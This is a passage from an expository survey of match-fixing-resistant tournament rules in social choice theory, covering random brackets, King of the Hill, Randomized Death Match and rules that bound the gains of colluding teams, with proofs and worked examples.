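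An impossibility returns for larger groups of teams. Altman and colleagues left open whether a non-imposing rule could also be safe from groups of three that fix the matches among themselves. The four-team rule is not safe from such groups, because in the example where c is champion, a, b and d gain as a group if a loses to b.

No such rule exists for four or more teams. If reversing x against y moved the title from one outsider to another, x, y and the new champion could gain as a group. The reversal can therefore only move the title between x and y, so whether a team is champion depends only on its own matches. Suppose x is champion after one result of their match and y after the other. Changing y's other results cannot affect whether x is champion, so x still loses the title when the match is reversed, and y must still receive it. The same holds if x's other results change. The title therefore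 always goes to x or y, depending only on their match, so no other team can win.

### The price of preventing match fixing

The recursive rule uses few of the matches. With four teams, it uses two of the six. With seven, it uses at most four of the 21, and with ten, at most six of the 45.

It also treats teams very unequally. If every match were a coin toss, four teams would each have a 1/4 chance of becoming champion. With seven teams, a, b and c would still have a 1/4 chance each, but the other four would have only a 1/16 chance each. Copeland's rule with a fixed tie-break also favours some teams, but only when they are level on points.

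The rule can produce absurd results. Suppose b beats everyone, c beats a and d, and a beats d. Because a lost to both b and c, the four-team rule makes d champion, even though d lost all three of its matches and b won all of its own. In the six-team version, f can be champion only if d beats a, regardless of f's own results.

Altman and colleagues defend giving up Condorcet-consistency in elections, where it conflicts with other basic requirements, such as that nobody should be worse off for having voted. They acknowledge that their rule may still look unreasonable and suggest searching for others with better properties. Their defence does little for this rule, because it can elect an alternative that every voter ranks last. Pairwise nonmanipulability allows this outcome, whereas strategyproofness and non-imposition (every alternative can win) together rule it out because they imply unanimity.

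Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, find it hard to imagine a successful sporting competition in which a player could win every match and leave with nothing. Most later researchers have agreed, according to Ding, Li and Wang (2026) in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*. These researchers keep Condorcet-consistency and use chance to limit how much a pair can gain.

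Organisers can also keep likely colluders out of the same competition. Under its 2026–27 Champions League regulations, UEFA does not let anyone control or influence more than one club in its club competitions. If two linked clubs qualify, it normally admits only one, giving priority to the club that qualified for the more prestigious competition. Clubs without a common owner can still agree to fix a single match, so UEFA bars a club for one season if it concludes that the club has been involved in arranging a match at any time since March 2016.

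## The random single-elimination bracket: how much a fixed match can gain

Organisers who cannot keep linked clubs out of the same competition can still try to make match fixing less rewarding. Under any deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule for three or more teams, fixing one match can take some pair of teams from no chance of the title to certain victory. A randomised rule can reduce this gain.

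Schneider and colleagues argue that whether a team loses on purpose because it shares a sponsor with its opponent or because the opponent bribes it, the benefit grows with the increase in the pair's joint chance of winning the tournament. Investigations, penalties or a bad conscience can more easily outweigh a smaller increase. They therefore look for the smallest α for which a Condorcet-consistent rule can be 2-SNM-α, meaning that no pair can raise its joint chance by more than α.

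### The price of exact safety

Altman and Kleinberg had instead required that no pair gain anything by fixing their match, and asked for the highest probability of winning that a rule could still guarantee to a Condorcet winner.

The three-cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, gives a limit for both problems. Suppose a rule elects a Condorcet winner with probability at least w, and no pair can gain more than α. Any two of the three teams can make one of them a Condorcet winner by reversing their match, so they must already have a joint chance of at least w − α. Adding up the three pairs counts each team twice, and the teams' chances sum to at most 1, so

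3(w − α) ≤ 2.

If no pair can gain by fixing its match (α = 0), a rule can guarantee an undefeated team at most a 2/3 chance of winning (w ≤ 2/3). Under every Condorcet-consistent rule (w = 1), some pair can gain at least 1/3 (α ≥ 1/3). Adding teams that lose to a, b and c extends both limits to larger tournaments.

The same limit of 1/3 applies to Condorcet-consistent randomized rules when voters manipulate, because a voter who values her top two choices almost equally mainly wants one of them to win, as do two teams that share a prize.

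Under the randomized Copeland rule, colluding teams cannot raise their joint chance of winning the title by fixing matches between them. Each team's chance is proportional to its number of wins, and a fixed match only moves a win from one colluding team to another. This holds for coalitions of any size. However, the rule gives an undefeated team among n only a 2/n chance of the title.

Altman and Kleinberg proved that a rule exactly safe from groups of three cannot guarantee an unbeaten team more than a 2/n chance of winning. One can assume that the rule treats all teams equally, because randomly shuffling their names would make it do so. Suppose the teams are ranked so that each beats everyone below it, and take three teams in a row. If the highest loses to the lowest, the three form a cycle and have equal chances. The fix changes neither the combined chance of the highest and lowest teams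 nor that of all three, so the middle team's original chance must be the average of the other two. Chances therefore fall in equal steps from top to bottom, and the top team gets at most twice the average of 1/n.

A rule that only has to be safe from manipulation by pairs can give an undefeated team a better chance of winning. Altman and Kleinberg computed the highest chance such a rule can guarantee in small tournaments. With six teams it is about 62%, compared with 33% under the randomized Copeland rule. It falls to 50% if the rule must also be monotone and never elect a team that loses every match. Few sports would accept denying an undefeated team the title in more than a third of cases, let alone half.

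### The random bracket

Schneider and colleagues proved that the random single-elimination bracket attains the limit of 1/3. This rule places the teams at random in a knockout draw. If the number of teams is not a power of two, dummy teams that lose to every real team fill the empty places, so a team that draws a dummy gets a bye. The rule is Condorcet-consistent because a team that would beat every other team wins from any position in the draw. It is also monotone, like any other knockout.

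Suppose a, b and c form the usual three-cycle and all beat a fourth team, d. There are three possible sets of first-round matches, all equally likely.

| First round | Champion if all play honestly | Champion if a loses to b on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d | c | b |
| a–c and b–d | b | b |
| a–d and b–c | a | b |

The fix raises the chance that a or b wins the title from 2/3 to 1. It helps them only in the first draw. In the second, a loses before it can meet b, and in the third, a and b meet in the final, so one of them wins anyway.

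The general proof shows that for every draw in which a fix could help, there are at least two in which it could not. Suppose a beats b in a larger tournament but considers losing to b on purpose. The fix can help only if a and b meet and a would not win the title after beating b. Call such a draw bad. In a bad draw, at least one of the opponents a could face after b would beat a. Let c be the last opponent who would do so.

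Suppose a and b meet in round h. Each of them gets there by winning a section of the draw, and c wins a section of the same size. Two swaps turn the bad draw into draws that are not bad:

- Swapping b's section with c's makes a meet c in round h and lose before it can meet b.
- Swapping a's section with c's makes b meet c in round h. If a and b still meet later, a can beat every opponent that remains, because c was the last one that could stop it. The pair then wins the title whichever of them goes through.

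In the table, these swaps turn the first draw into the second and third.

The count works only if no draw arises twice. The first swap is easy to undo, because after it c is the first opponent that beats a. The second can be ambiguous, because b may already have beaten another team that would also beat a. Schneider and colleagues remove the ambiguity by exchanging each such team, along with its part of the draw, for the opponent that a beat in the same round. The two kinds of new draw never coincide, because c is in a's part of the draw in one and in b's part in the other. Therefore, at most a third of all draws are bad, and a fix gains the pair at most one title in each bad draw.

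This limits the absolute gain, but not the ratio of the new chance to the old one. Ding and colleagues point out that a pair's joint chance can rise from zero under the random bracket.

The limit also assumes that the teams arrange the fix before they know the draw. In the first row of the table, neither a nor b would win the title without a fix, so once they have seen that draw, the fix gains them a whole title, three times as much as before. Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible, though this inconveniences athletes and spectators and may reduce ticket sales. Late publication would be easier in sports such as Olympic taekwondo, where a whole competition takes place at one venue in one day. Since even the best rule leaves a gain of a third of a title, they think deterring match fixing at the Olympics might require penalties roughly as weighty as a gold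 medal.

A fixed match can gain a pair of teams more under several other formats than under the random bracket. Suppose that, among eight teams, the strongest loses only to the weakest, which loses all its other matches. If the weakest team throws that one match, the strongest becomes a Condorcet winner. All eight teams belong to the top cycle before the fix, so if the rule draws a champion from the top cycle at random, the pair's joint chance of winning rises from 1/4 to 1. Under another rule, which removes teams at random until one of those left beats all the others, the pair gains about 48 percentage points. Under the random bracket it gains 1/7, or about 14 points, because the two can meet only in the first round.

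Of the rules that Schneider and colleagues studied, Copeland's rule allows the largest gain from a fixed match. Suppose seven teams sit in a circle and each beats the next three, so that all have three wins. However the rule breaks the tie, at least one pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/7 of winning the title. If the stronger of the two loses their match on purpose, the other finishes with four wins, more than any other team, and takes the title. The pair's combined chance rises by at least 5/7. As the number of teams grows, the gain approaches 1.

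### King of the Hill and covered teams

The random bracket can elect a covered team, meaning that some other team beats both it and every team it beats. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, give an example with eight teams, A to H. Team A beats only B, C and E, while H beats those three and also A, so H covers A. A can still win if the first round is A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. If G beats H, C beats D, and E beats both F and G, then A plays only B, C and E.

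Their alternative, the randomized King of the Hill rule, never elects a covered team. If a remaining team beats all the others, it is champion. Otherwise, the rule picks a remaining team at random, removes it and every team it beats, and repeats.

A covered team cannot win. Suppose u covers v. For v to win, the rule must first remove u, either by drawing u or by drawing some team x that beats u. Drawing u also removes v, because u beats v. Drawing x removes v as well, because x must beat v; if v beat x, then u would also beat x. So v goes out no later than u.

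The teams that can win are exactly those that Banks showed sophisticated voters can elect by successive elimination under some ordering of a fixed field. All of these teams are uncovered, but some uncovered teams may not be able to win.

King of the Hill is also monotone and 2-SNM-1/3. Suppose u beats v, and the pair considers reversing the result. Both teams stay in until the rule draws u, v, or another team that beats at least one of them. If no other team that beats either of them remains, one of the two will be champion whoever wins their match. Otherwise, at least three teams are equally likely to be the first such draw. If it is a third team, that team eliminates u or v before their match matters. If it is v, the pair does at least as well with the honest result. The fix can therefore help only if u is drawn, which happens with probability at most 1/3.

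Sports fans may still prefer the bracket, which needs far fewer matches. King of the Hill may require the drawn team to play every remaining team, and a team can be eliminated because it was drawn at a bad time.

### When results are uncertain

So far, the colluding teams have known how every other match would end. Schneider and colleagues show that uncertainty about these results cannot raise the limit on the teams' gain. If a pair can gain at most α for each possible set of results, it can gain at most α on average, even when the results are correlated.

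Uncertainty can lower the limit, however. If every match were a fair coin toss, the pair would gain nothing from a fix under the random bracket, because whichever team went through would have the same chance of winning the title. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, assume that results are independent and that no team wins any match with probability above 1/2 + ε. They prove that a pair can then gain at most

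ε/3 + 2ε²/3

under the random bracket, and that no Condorcet-consistent rule has a lower limit. Randomized Death Match, the subject of the next section, attains it too.

The table gives the limit for several values.

| Highest chance any team has of winning a match | Most a pair can gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 4 percentage points |
| 75% | 12.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 24 percentage points |
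| 100% | 33.3 percentage points |

Their proof takes the tournament one round at a time. If the two teams meet in a given round with probability b, then with probability at least 2b the round ends any chance of gaining from a fix before they have met. This happens if one of them is eliminated, or if every team that has a better chance against one of them than against the other is eliminated, since the two are then interchangeable. Their match can therefore matter at most a third of the time, which also gives a second proof of the original limit.

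When the two teams do meet, the fix changes the result only if the intended winner would otherwise have lost, which has a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. Whichever team goes through faces the same later opponents, so replacing one with the other raises the chance of winning the title by at most 2ε. Multiplying these two bounds by 1/3 gives the formula.

The three-cycle again shows that the limit cannot be lower. Suppose each team in the cycle beats the next with probability 1/2 + ε. Under any rule, some pair's joint chance of winning is at most 2/3. Ding and Weinberg show that fixing a match can raise this chance by the full amount in the formula.

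The improvement is smaller than it looks for many real competitions, because ε depends on the most one-sided match in the tournament. A single match with a near-certain winner brings the guarantee back to almost 1/3, even if the colluding teams are evenly matched with everyone they might meet. Ding and Weinberg left open whether King of the Hill attains the lower limit. Their argument requires that no team play more than once in a round, but King of the Hill draws one team to play all the others.

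### Coalitions of three or more

The three-cycle argument extends to larger coalitions. Seat 2k − 1 teams in a circle, and let each beat the next k − 1 and lose to the previous k − 1. Any k neighbours include a team that loses only to the other k − 1, so they can make it a Condorcet winner. Some such group starts with a joint chance of at most k/(2k − 1). Every Condorcet-consistent rule therefore lets some coalition of k teams gain at least

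(k − 1)/(2k − 1).

This bound is 1/3 for pairs, 2/5 for groups of three and 3/7 for groups of four, and it approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule attains the bound for each k, although their simulations indicated that none of the formats they had studied did.

Schvartzman and colleagues refuted the conjecture for very large coalitions. They used a lottery that picks each team with the probability that a player names it in the equilibrium of the game behind the bipartisan set. They proved that if any Condorcet-consistent rule could limit every coalition's gain to 1/2, this lottery would too. But they found a six-team tournament in which three teams can raise their joint chance of winning under the lottery from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9.

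To find a specific tournament size at which every rule fails, Schvartzman and colleagues replaced each of the six teams with 313 copies, arranged in a circle like the one above. Any rule that limits gains to 1/2 must then give each set of copies almost exactly the probability that the lottery gives the original team. But the 939 copies of the three colluding teams could then gain more than 1/2, which contradicts that limit, so no Condorcet-consistent rule for 1,878 teams is 939-SNM-1/2. Schvartzman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would organise a coalition of this size. Their result leaves open whether a rule can attain 2/5 for groups of three.

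They also used the lottery to build a rule that limits the gain to 2/3 for coalitions of every size. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule draws from the equilibrium lottery with probability 2/3 and picks a team uniformly at random with probability 1/3. No team is more likely to beat a team drawn from the equilibrium lottery than to lose to it, so any team and the teams that beat it together hold at least half of the lottery's probability. A coalition that can create a Condorcet winner must include such a group, so it starts with a joint chance of at least 1/3 and gains at most 2/3. Any other coalition can affect only the equilibrium lottery, which the rule uses with probability 2/3, so it also gains at most 2/3.

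This rule is not monotone, so a single team may gain by losing on purpose. The random bracket and King of the Hill are monotone, but large coalitions can raise their joint chance of winning by almost 1 under either rule.

In *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup describe the first explicit family of monotone, Condorcet-consistent rules that keeps the limit below 1 for every k, however many teams take part. Their rules generalize the random bracket to matches among d teams, where d is at least k. A team that beats the other d − 1 advances, and if no team does, the rule picks one of the d at random.

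With k = d = 3, three colluding teams have at least a 2/9 chance of landing in different thirds of the draw, where they can meet only in the final. They can fix a match there only if at least two of them qualify. Those teams already have a joint chance of at least 2/3 of winning whenever no finalist beats the other two, so a fix can add at most 1/3. Even if the colluding teams achieve the maximum gain of 1 in all other draws, their expected gain is at most 1 − (2/9) × (2/3), or about 0.85. Using d = 5 lowers this limit to about 0.81. For seven colluding teams and d = 7, the limit is 0.998, which offers little deterrence.

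For groups of three, their SignificantOnly rule does much better. It is monotone, 2-SNM-1/3 and 3-SNM-1/2, and applies to six or more teams. A Condorcet winner always takes the title. Otherwise, the chances depend on which teams have only one or two defeats, because three colluding teams can make such a team undefeated:

- If two or three teams have exactly one defeat, they and the teams that beat them, three teams in all, get 1/3 each.
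- If only one team has exactly one defeat, that team and the one that beat it get 1/3 each. Any other team that has two defeats, or that beat a team with two defeats, gets 1/9. The rest share what is left.
- If the fewest defeats any team has is two, the teams with two defeats and those that beat them get 1/6 each, and the rest share what is left.
- If every team has at least three defeats, all have the same chance.

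In the third case, for example, three teams that can create a Condorcet winner already have a joint chance of 1/2, so they can gain at most another 1/2. Raising their joint chance would reduce what they could gain, but teams in the fourth case could then gain more by fixing matches to get into the third.

| Largest coalition | Gain that no Condorcet-consistent rule can prevent | Limit that some rule attains |
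|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three teams | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Four teams | 3/7 | 2/3, but not monotone |
| Any size | Slightly more than 1/2 | 2/3, but not monotone |

A good rule for a small tournament could narrow the gap for groups of three colluding teams. Mikšaník and colleagues show how to extend such a rule to larger tournaments if it always elects a member of the top cycle. The organisers split the larger field at random into as many equal pools as the small rule has places, draw a finalist from the top cycle of each pool, and apply the small rule to the finalists. Colluding teams usually land in different pools, where they cannot affect who reaches the final. If a rule for 25 teams attained 2/5, this method would give a limit of 0.496 for larger tournaments, just below the current 1/2. Finding such a rule by computer is difficult because the number of possible tournaments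 grows quickly with the number of teams. In 2026, Ding and colleagues still listed 1/2 as the result for groups of three.

### Several prizes

Most competitions also reward teams that do not come first. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that rank all the teams and award a prize for each place, with no prize larger than the one above it. Colluding teams want to maximize their combined expected winnings.

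Their rule, Nested Randomized King of the Hill, picks a team at random, ranks the teams that beat it above it and the teams that lost to it below it, then repeats this within each group. A covered team always finishes below the team that covers it. If all prizes lie between 0 and 1, no pair can gain more than 1/3 in total. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit for all such prizes, because they include a single prize of 1 for the champion.

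A second prize changes the incentives. Suppose b beats a and c, and c beats a, so the rule ranks them b, c, a. If the top two places are each worth 1 and third place is worth nothing, a and b together win 1. But if b loses to a on purpose, the three teams form a cycle, and each has a 2/3 chance of a prize. The pair's expected total rises by 1/3 to 4/3, the largest gain the theorem allows. With a single prize for first place, the same fix would lower the pair's expected total by 1/3.

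No coalition can gain when prizes are evenly spaced. With n teams, first place gets 1, second gets (n−2)/(n−1), and so on down to 0 for last. Dale and colleagues prove that under their rule a team with x wins has an expected rank of n − x, so its expected prize is x/(n−1). Fixing matches within a coalition doesn't change its total wins, and losing to outsiders can only reduce them. The randomized Copeland rule prevents gains for the same reason, but only Dale and colleagues' rule guarantees that an undefeated team finishes first.

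The drawback is that the top prizes must be nearly equal. In a league of 20 teams, the runner-up would receive 18/19 of the champion's prize, or about 95%. If each prize differs from the evenly spaced one by at most ε, a coalition of k teams can gain at most 2kε. For a pair, this bound is lower than the general limit of 1/3 only if ε is below 1/12.

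## Randomized Death Match: colluding teams that also care about themselves

The limits in the previous section assume that two colluding teams care only about their joint chance of winning. But a team that throws a match usually lowers its own chance of winning the title, and it may refuse unless its partner gains a lot. Randomized Death Match is useful for studying such teams because its probabilities are easy to calculate. Like the random bracket, it limits a pair's joint gain to 1/3.

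### How the rule works

Ding and Weinberg introduced Randomized Death Match. Once all the matches are over, the organisers draw two of the remaining teams at random, eliminate the one that lost the match between them, and repeat until only one team remains.

With n teams there are n(n−1)/2 possible first draws. A team goes out first if the draw pairs it with a team that beat it, so the probability of this is its number of defeats divided by n(n−1)/2. If r(T) is the chance that a given team or group of teams wins tournament T, then

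n(n−1)/2 × r(T) = the sum, over all teams v, of (defeats of v) × r(T without v).

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a. The table shows what can happen after the first draw.

| First team out | Probability | Results among the other three | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/6 | b beats c and d | b |
| b | 1/6 | c beats a and d | c |
| c | 1/6 | Three-cycle | a, b or d, with equal chances |
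| d | 2/6 | Three-cycle | a, b or c, with equal chances |

These add up to winning chances of 3/18 for a, 9/18 for b, 5/18 for c and 1/18 for d. If a throws its match to b, then b is undefeated and certain to win. This raises the pair's joint chance from 2/3 to 1, the largest gain that Death Match allows.

Dinev and Weinberg (2023), in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match*, set out the rule's basic properties. It is Condorcet-consistent because no draw can eliminate an undefeated team. The champion always comes from the top cycle because no team outside it can eliminate one inside. The rule is also monotone because, for any sequence of draws, throwing a match makes no difference until its two teams are drawn together, and then it eliminates the team that threw it.

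Unlike King of the Hill, Death Match can elect a covered team. In the example, c covers d because it beats both d and a, the only team d beats. But d wins if b eliminates c, a eliminates b, and d eliminates a.

### Measuring the gain as a ratio

The random bracket's additive limit of 1/3 still allows a pair to raise its joint chance of winning from zero. This is arguably worse than a rise from 2/3 to 1, because a pair with no honest chance of the title can win it by cheating.

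In the four-team example, neither a nor d can win under any of the bracket's three possible draws. If d throws its match to a, then a wins the draw that pairs a with d and b with c in the first round, so the pair's joint chance rises from 0 to 1/3. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) gives this example and proposes a different limit. A rule is 2-MNM-δ if no two teams can multiply their joint chance of winning by more than δ by fixing their match, so a pair that starts with no chance still has none after a fix.

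No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a δ below 3/2, because some pair in a three-cycle can always raise its joint chance of winning from at most 2/3 to 1.

Pennock and colleagues designed a rule with δ = 7/2, called NormalizedGeometricWinCountScore. An undefeated team always wins. If no team is undefeated, a team with one defeat scores 1, a team with two scores 1/2, a team with three scores 1/4 and so on, and each team's chance of winning is proportional to its score. Fixing a match halves one team's score and doubles the other's. This at most doubles the pair's joint chance, unless it makes one of them undefeated. In that case, the team had one defeat before the fix, so its score was 1. Since all the scores add up to at most 7/2, its chance without the fix was at least 2/7.

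In September 2026, Ding and colleagues proved that Death Match attains the best possible limit, 3/2. In the example, it lets d and a raise their joint chance only from 2/9 to 1/3, a factor of 3/2.

Their proof is by induction on the number of teams. Suppose i beats j and considers throwing the match. If an outsider goes out first, the same question arises in a smaller tournament, where the limit already holds. If i or j goes out first, their match no longer matters. Let A be j's chance of winning once i is out, and B be i's chance once j is out. If i has p defeats and j has q, these two cases contribute pA + qB to the honest side of the recursion. The fix adds a defeat to i and removes one from j, so they then contribute (p+1)A + (q−1)B. Subtracting this from 3/2 times the honest contribution leaves

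(p/2 − 1)A + (q/2 + 1)B.

If i has two or more defeats, the expression is never negative, which proves the limit. If i has none, the pair is already certain to win. In the remaining case, p = 1, the expression can be negative, but no lower than −1/2.

Let x be the only team that beats i. If x is undefeated, the pair has no chance with or without the fix. If some team beats x, then x may be eliminated first, which leaves i undefeated and gives the pair an honest chance of 1. The chance after the fix is at most 1, so 3/2 times the honest chance exceeds it by at least 1/2, which is enough to make up the shortfall.

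### Three colluding teams and duplicate entries

Dinev and Weinberg used the same recursion to show that three colluding teams can raise their joint chance of winning Death Match by at most 31/60, or about 52 percentage points. In their worst case, u, v and w collude against a and b. Team u beats v and w, v beats w, and w beats both outsiders. The outsiders each beat u and v, and a beats b. The colluding teams have a joint chance of winning of 29/60 if they play honestly, but if u and v both deliberately lose to w, then w is undefeated and certain to win.

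The proof that no tournament is worse depends on how many matches the colluding teams lose to outsiders. If they lose at least five, the recursion limits the gain to 1/2. If they lose four or fewer, the proof consists of 11 cases worked out by hand. For groups of three, the SignificantOnly rule in the previous section has a limit of 1/2, slightly lower than the overall limit for Randomized Death Match.

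Dinev and Weinberg also consider a competitor that enters several copies of itself, as when someone submits many near-identical proposals to a vote. The copies all have the same results against everyone else, and the competitor can choose the results between them. Under Death Match, this choice doesn't affect the chance that one of them wins. That chance approaches zero as the number of copies grows, unless the original was undefeated.

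The three-cycle shows why entering extra copies of a team can reduce their joint chance of winning. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and a enters m copies. The chance that one of the copies wins is 2m/((m+1)(m+2)), which is 1/3 for one or two copies but only about 15% for ten. The copies are likely to eliminate b, the only team that can beat c, and then c beats all of them.

### Teams that put their own chances first

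Every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes rewards match fixing, yet match fixing seems rarer than this would imply. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) suggests that two colluding teams may find it hard to share the benefit. The winner might not hand over the promised share of the prize, and the loser risks a penalty and damage to its reputation.

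In their model, a team throws a match only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the loss in the team's own chance of winning the tournament. A rule is 2-NM for λ if no pair can ever fix a match in a way that meets this condition. When λ = 0, teams care only about their joint chance, as in the previous section. When λ is infinite, a team colludes only if it gives up nothing, and Altman and Kleinberg found Condorcet-consistent rules that prevent all such fixes.

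For a monotone rule, the condition means that one team's gain from colluding is never more than λ + 1 times its partner's loss. A team with λ = 1 therefore values its own chance of the title twice as much as its partner's. In the four-team example under Death Match, a's chance of the title falls by 1/6 and b's rises by 1/2, so their combined chance rises by 1/3, twice a's loss. The two collude exactly when λ is below 2.

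Schvartzman (2024), in *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?*, suggests that this kind of selfishness may explain why collusion is rare in high-stakes sport. Another possible explanation he gives is that the theory concentrates on the worst cases, which may seldom arise. The rarity of collusion alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it is only weak evidence about the value of λ for real teams.

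No Condorcet-consistent rule can be 2-NM for any λ below 1. In the three-cycle, let p, q and r be the chances that a, b and c win. If a throws its match to b, b's chance rises by 1 − q and a's falls by p, so the rule must satisfy 1 − q ≤ (λ+1)p. The other two pairs give similar conditions. Adding all three gives 3 − (p+q+r) ≤ (λ+1)(p+q+r). The three chances sum to at most 1, so λ must be at least 1.

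Death Match is far from this bound in large tournaments. One such tournament has n teams in an order where each beats all those below it, except that the last beats the first. Researchers call the first team "superman" and the last "kryptonite". The four-team example has this structure, with the order b, c, d, a.

Under Death Match, kryptonite wins only if it avoids every draw until superman is the only other team left, which happens with probability 2/(n(n−1)). Superman loses only if some draw pairs it with kryptonite, which happens with probability 2/n. If kryptonite throws their match, superman's chance of winning therefore rises by n−1 times as much as kryptonite's falls. Preventing the throw requires a λ of at least n−2.

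With 20 teams, kryptonite gives up about half a percentage point and superman gains ten, so λ must be at least 18. But the pair's joint chance of winning rises by a factor of just 1.1, from about 90.5% to 100%. The ratio can therefore be low even when the team that throws the match gives up very little compared with what its partner gains. Judged by λ, Death Match is no better than the Condorcet rule, which gives every team the same chance unless one is undefeated. The Condorcet rule needs a λ of n−2.

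Under the random bracket, no λ is high enough to deter collusion. In the four-team example, a has no chance of winning, so it loses nothing by throwing its match to b. King of the Hill has the same problem because covered teams have no chance of winning. Pennock and colleagues give an example with five teams in which each beats all those below it, except that the fourth and fifth both beat the first. The fourth covers the fifth, so the fifth loses nothing by throwing its match to the first, which raises the first team's chance from 2/5 to 1/2.

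### How the three limits are related

Ding and colleagues prove that every rule that is 2-NM for λ is also 2-MNM-(1+λ), and that every 2-MNM-δ rule is also 2-SNM-(δ−1)/δ.

For the first step, suppose two teams fix the match between them. Their joint chance of winning the tournament rises by at most λ times the drop in one member's chance. That drop is at most the member's original chance, which is no more than the pair's original joint chance. The new joint chance is therefore at most 1 + λ times the old one.

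For the second step, the old joint chance is at least the new joint chance divided by δ, so the gain is at most (1 − 1/δ) times the new joint chance. Since no chance exceeds 1, the gain is at most 1 − 1/δ = (δ−1)/δ. For Death Match, δ = 3/2, which gives another proof of the additive limit of 1/3.

Neither implication holds in reverse. The random bracket has an additive limit but no multiplicative one, and Death Match has a multiplicative limit but no fixed λ that works for every number of teams. A bound on λ implies both other limits, but those limits may be weak. Even the lowest possible value, λ = 1, guarantees only that a fix at most doubles a pair's joint chance and adds at most 1/2. Death Match has tighter limits on both measures.

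### Giving teams credit for the opponents they beat

A rule can deter a team from making its partner undefeated only if the team would give up enough of its own chance of winning. Suppose a is the only team that beats b. If a throws the match, b becomes undefeated and its chance of winning rises to 1, so b gains 1 minus its honest chance. For the rule to be 2-NM for λ, this gain must be at most λ + 1 times a's honest chance. Unless b is already almost certain to win, a must therefore have a substantial chance of winning, however many matches it has lost.

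The win-count rule with δ = 7/2 fails badly here. In the superman-kryptonite tournament with 20 teams, it gives superman a 1/3 chance of winning and kryptonite a 1 in 393,216 chance. By giving up its own chance, kryptonite can raise superman's by 2/3.

In 2025, Pennock and colleagues solved this problem with a second rule, NormalizedGeometricWinStrengthScore, which is monotone, Condorcet-consistent and 2-NM for λ = 11. It was the first rule for which a fixed λ works for any number of teams. Each team's new score is twice its old one plus the old scores of all the teams it beat. The new scores never add up to more than 14. If no team is undefeated, the rule divides each one by 14 to get a probability and shares any remaining probability equally among the teams.

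Kryptonite now gets credit for beating superman, whose old score is 1, so its chance is at least 1/14. Superman's new score is at least 2, so its chance is at least 2/14. If kryptonite throws their match, superman gains at most 12/14 and kryptonite loses at least 1/14. The gain is at most 12 times the loss, which corresponds to λ = 11.

### Blockers and their bonuses

Ding and colleagues reduced λ from 11 to 2 with a rule called BlockBonusedWinStrength, which gives extra credit to the teams that could create an undefeated champion by throwing a match.

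They call a team with exactly one defeat an almost-Condorcet winner. There can be at most three, because four such teams would play six matches among themselves, which would produce six defeats, and they can have only four in total. The team that beats an almost-Condorcet winner is its blocker. In the four-team example, a is b's blocker and b is c's.

The rule gives an almost-Condorcet winner a basic score of 1, and each further defeat divides a team's basic score by three. A team's strength is 3/2 times its own basic score plus the basic scores of all the teams it beat. Blockers get a bonus that depends on the number of almost-Condorcet winners.

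| Almost-Condorcet winners | Bonuses |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One | 89/36 for its blocker |
| Two | 13/6 for the one that beat the other, and 17/12 for the team that beat it |
| Three | 7/6 for each |

If no team is undefeated, the rule divides each team's total by 143/12 to get a probability, then shares any remaining probability equally. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, helped Ding and colleagues calculate the parameters.

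The single-winner bonus shows how these numbers produce λ = 2. An almost-Condorcet winner has a strength of at least 3/2. Its blocker has a strength of at least 1 for beating it, and the bonus raises this minimum to 125/36. If the blocker throws their match, the partner's score rises by at most 143/12 − 3/2 = 125/12, which is three times the blocker's minimum loss of 125/36.

The bonuses must not create new reasons to lose. Suppose i and h each have one defeat, and i beat h. If i loses another match on purpose, h may become the only almost-Condorcet winner, and i's bonus then rises by 11/36, from 13/6 to 89/36. But i's strength falls by more than 1, so i still does worse. Ding and colleagues check every way one match can change the bonuses, and prove that the rule is monotone and 2-NM for λ = 2.

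In the four-team example, Randomized Death Match selects a with probability 38/143, b with 63/143, c with 29/143 and d with 13/143. If a throws its match to b, it gives up all 38/143, or about 27 percentage points, compared with 17 under Death Match. The pair's combined probability of winning rises by 42/143, so a λ of about 1.1 is enough to prevent this manipulation.

Other tournaments require the full λ of 2. One example has a large group of teams that each win half their matches against one another, plus a team, j, that beats all of them except one, i. As the group grows, i's chance of winning the tournament approaches 29% and j's approaches 13%. If i throws its match to j, the pair's joint chance rises from about 42% to 100%, and this gain approaches twice the chance that i gives up.

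These figures also show the rule's drawbacks. Team j wins all but one of its matches but has less than half of i's chance of the title, even though i wins only about half of its matches. The rule spreads the remaining 58% of the probability equally over the whole field, so even a team that loses every match has some chance of the title. The pair can also gain much more by colluding than under Death Match, whether the gain is measured as a difference or as a ratio. Organisers who expect colluding teams to share the prize freely would therefore do better with Death Match.

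| Rule for n teams | Most a pair can multiply its chance by | λ needed to prevent collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random bracket | No limit | No λ is enough |
| Randomized Death Match | 3/2 | At least n−2 |
| Win-count rule | At most 7/2 | At least 2ⁿ⁻² − 1 |
| Win-strength rule | At most 12 | At most 11 |
| BlockBonusedWinStrength | At most 3 | 2 |
| Lower bound for any Condorcet-consistent rule | 3/2 | 1 |

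### Whether λ = 1 is attainable

In 2024, Pennock and colleagues conjectured that, for any number of teams, some monotone, Condorcet-consistent rule is 2-NM for λ = 1. If so, this rule could prevent all collusion between pairs as long as each team values its own chance of winning at least twice as much as its partner's.

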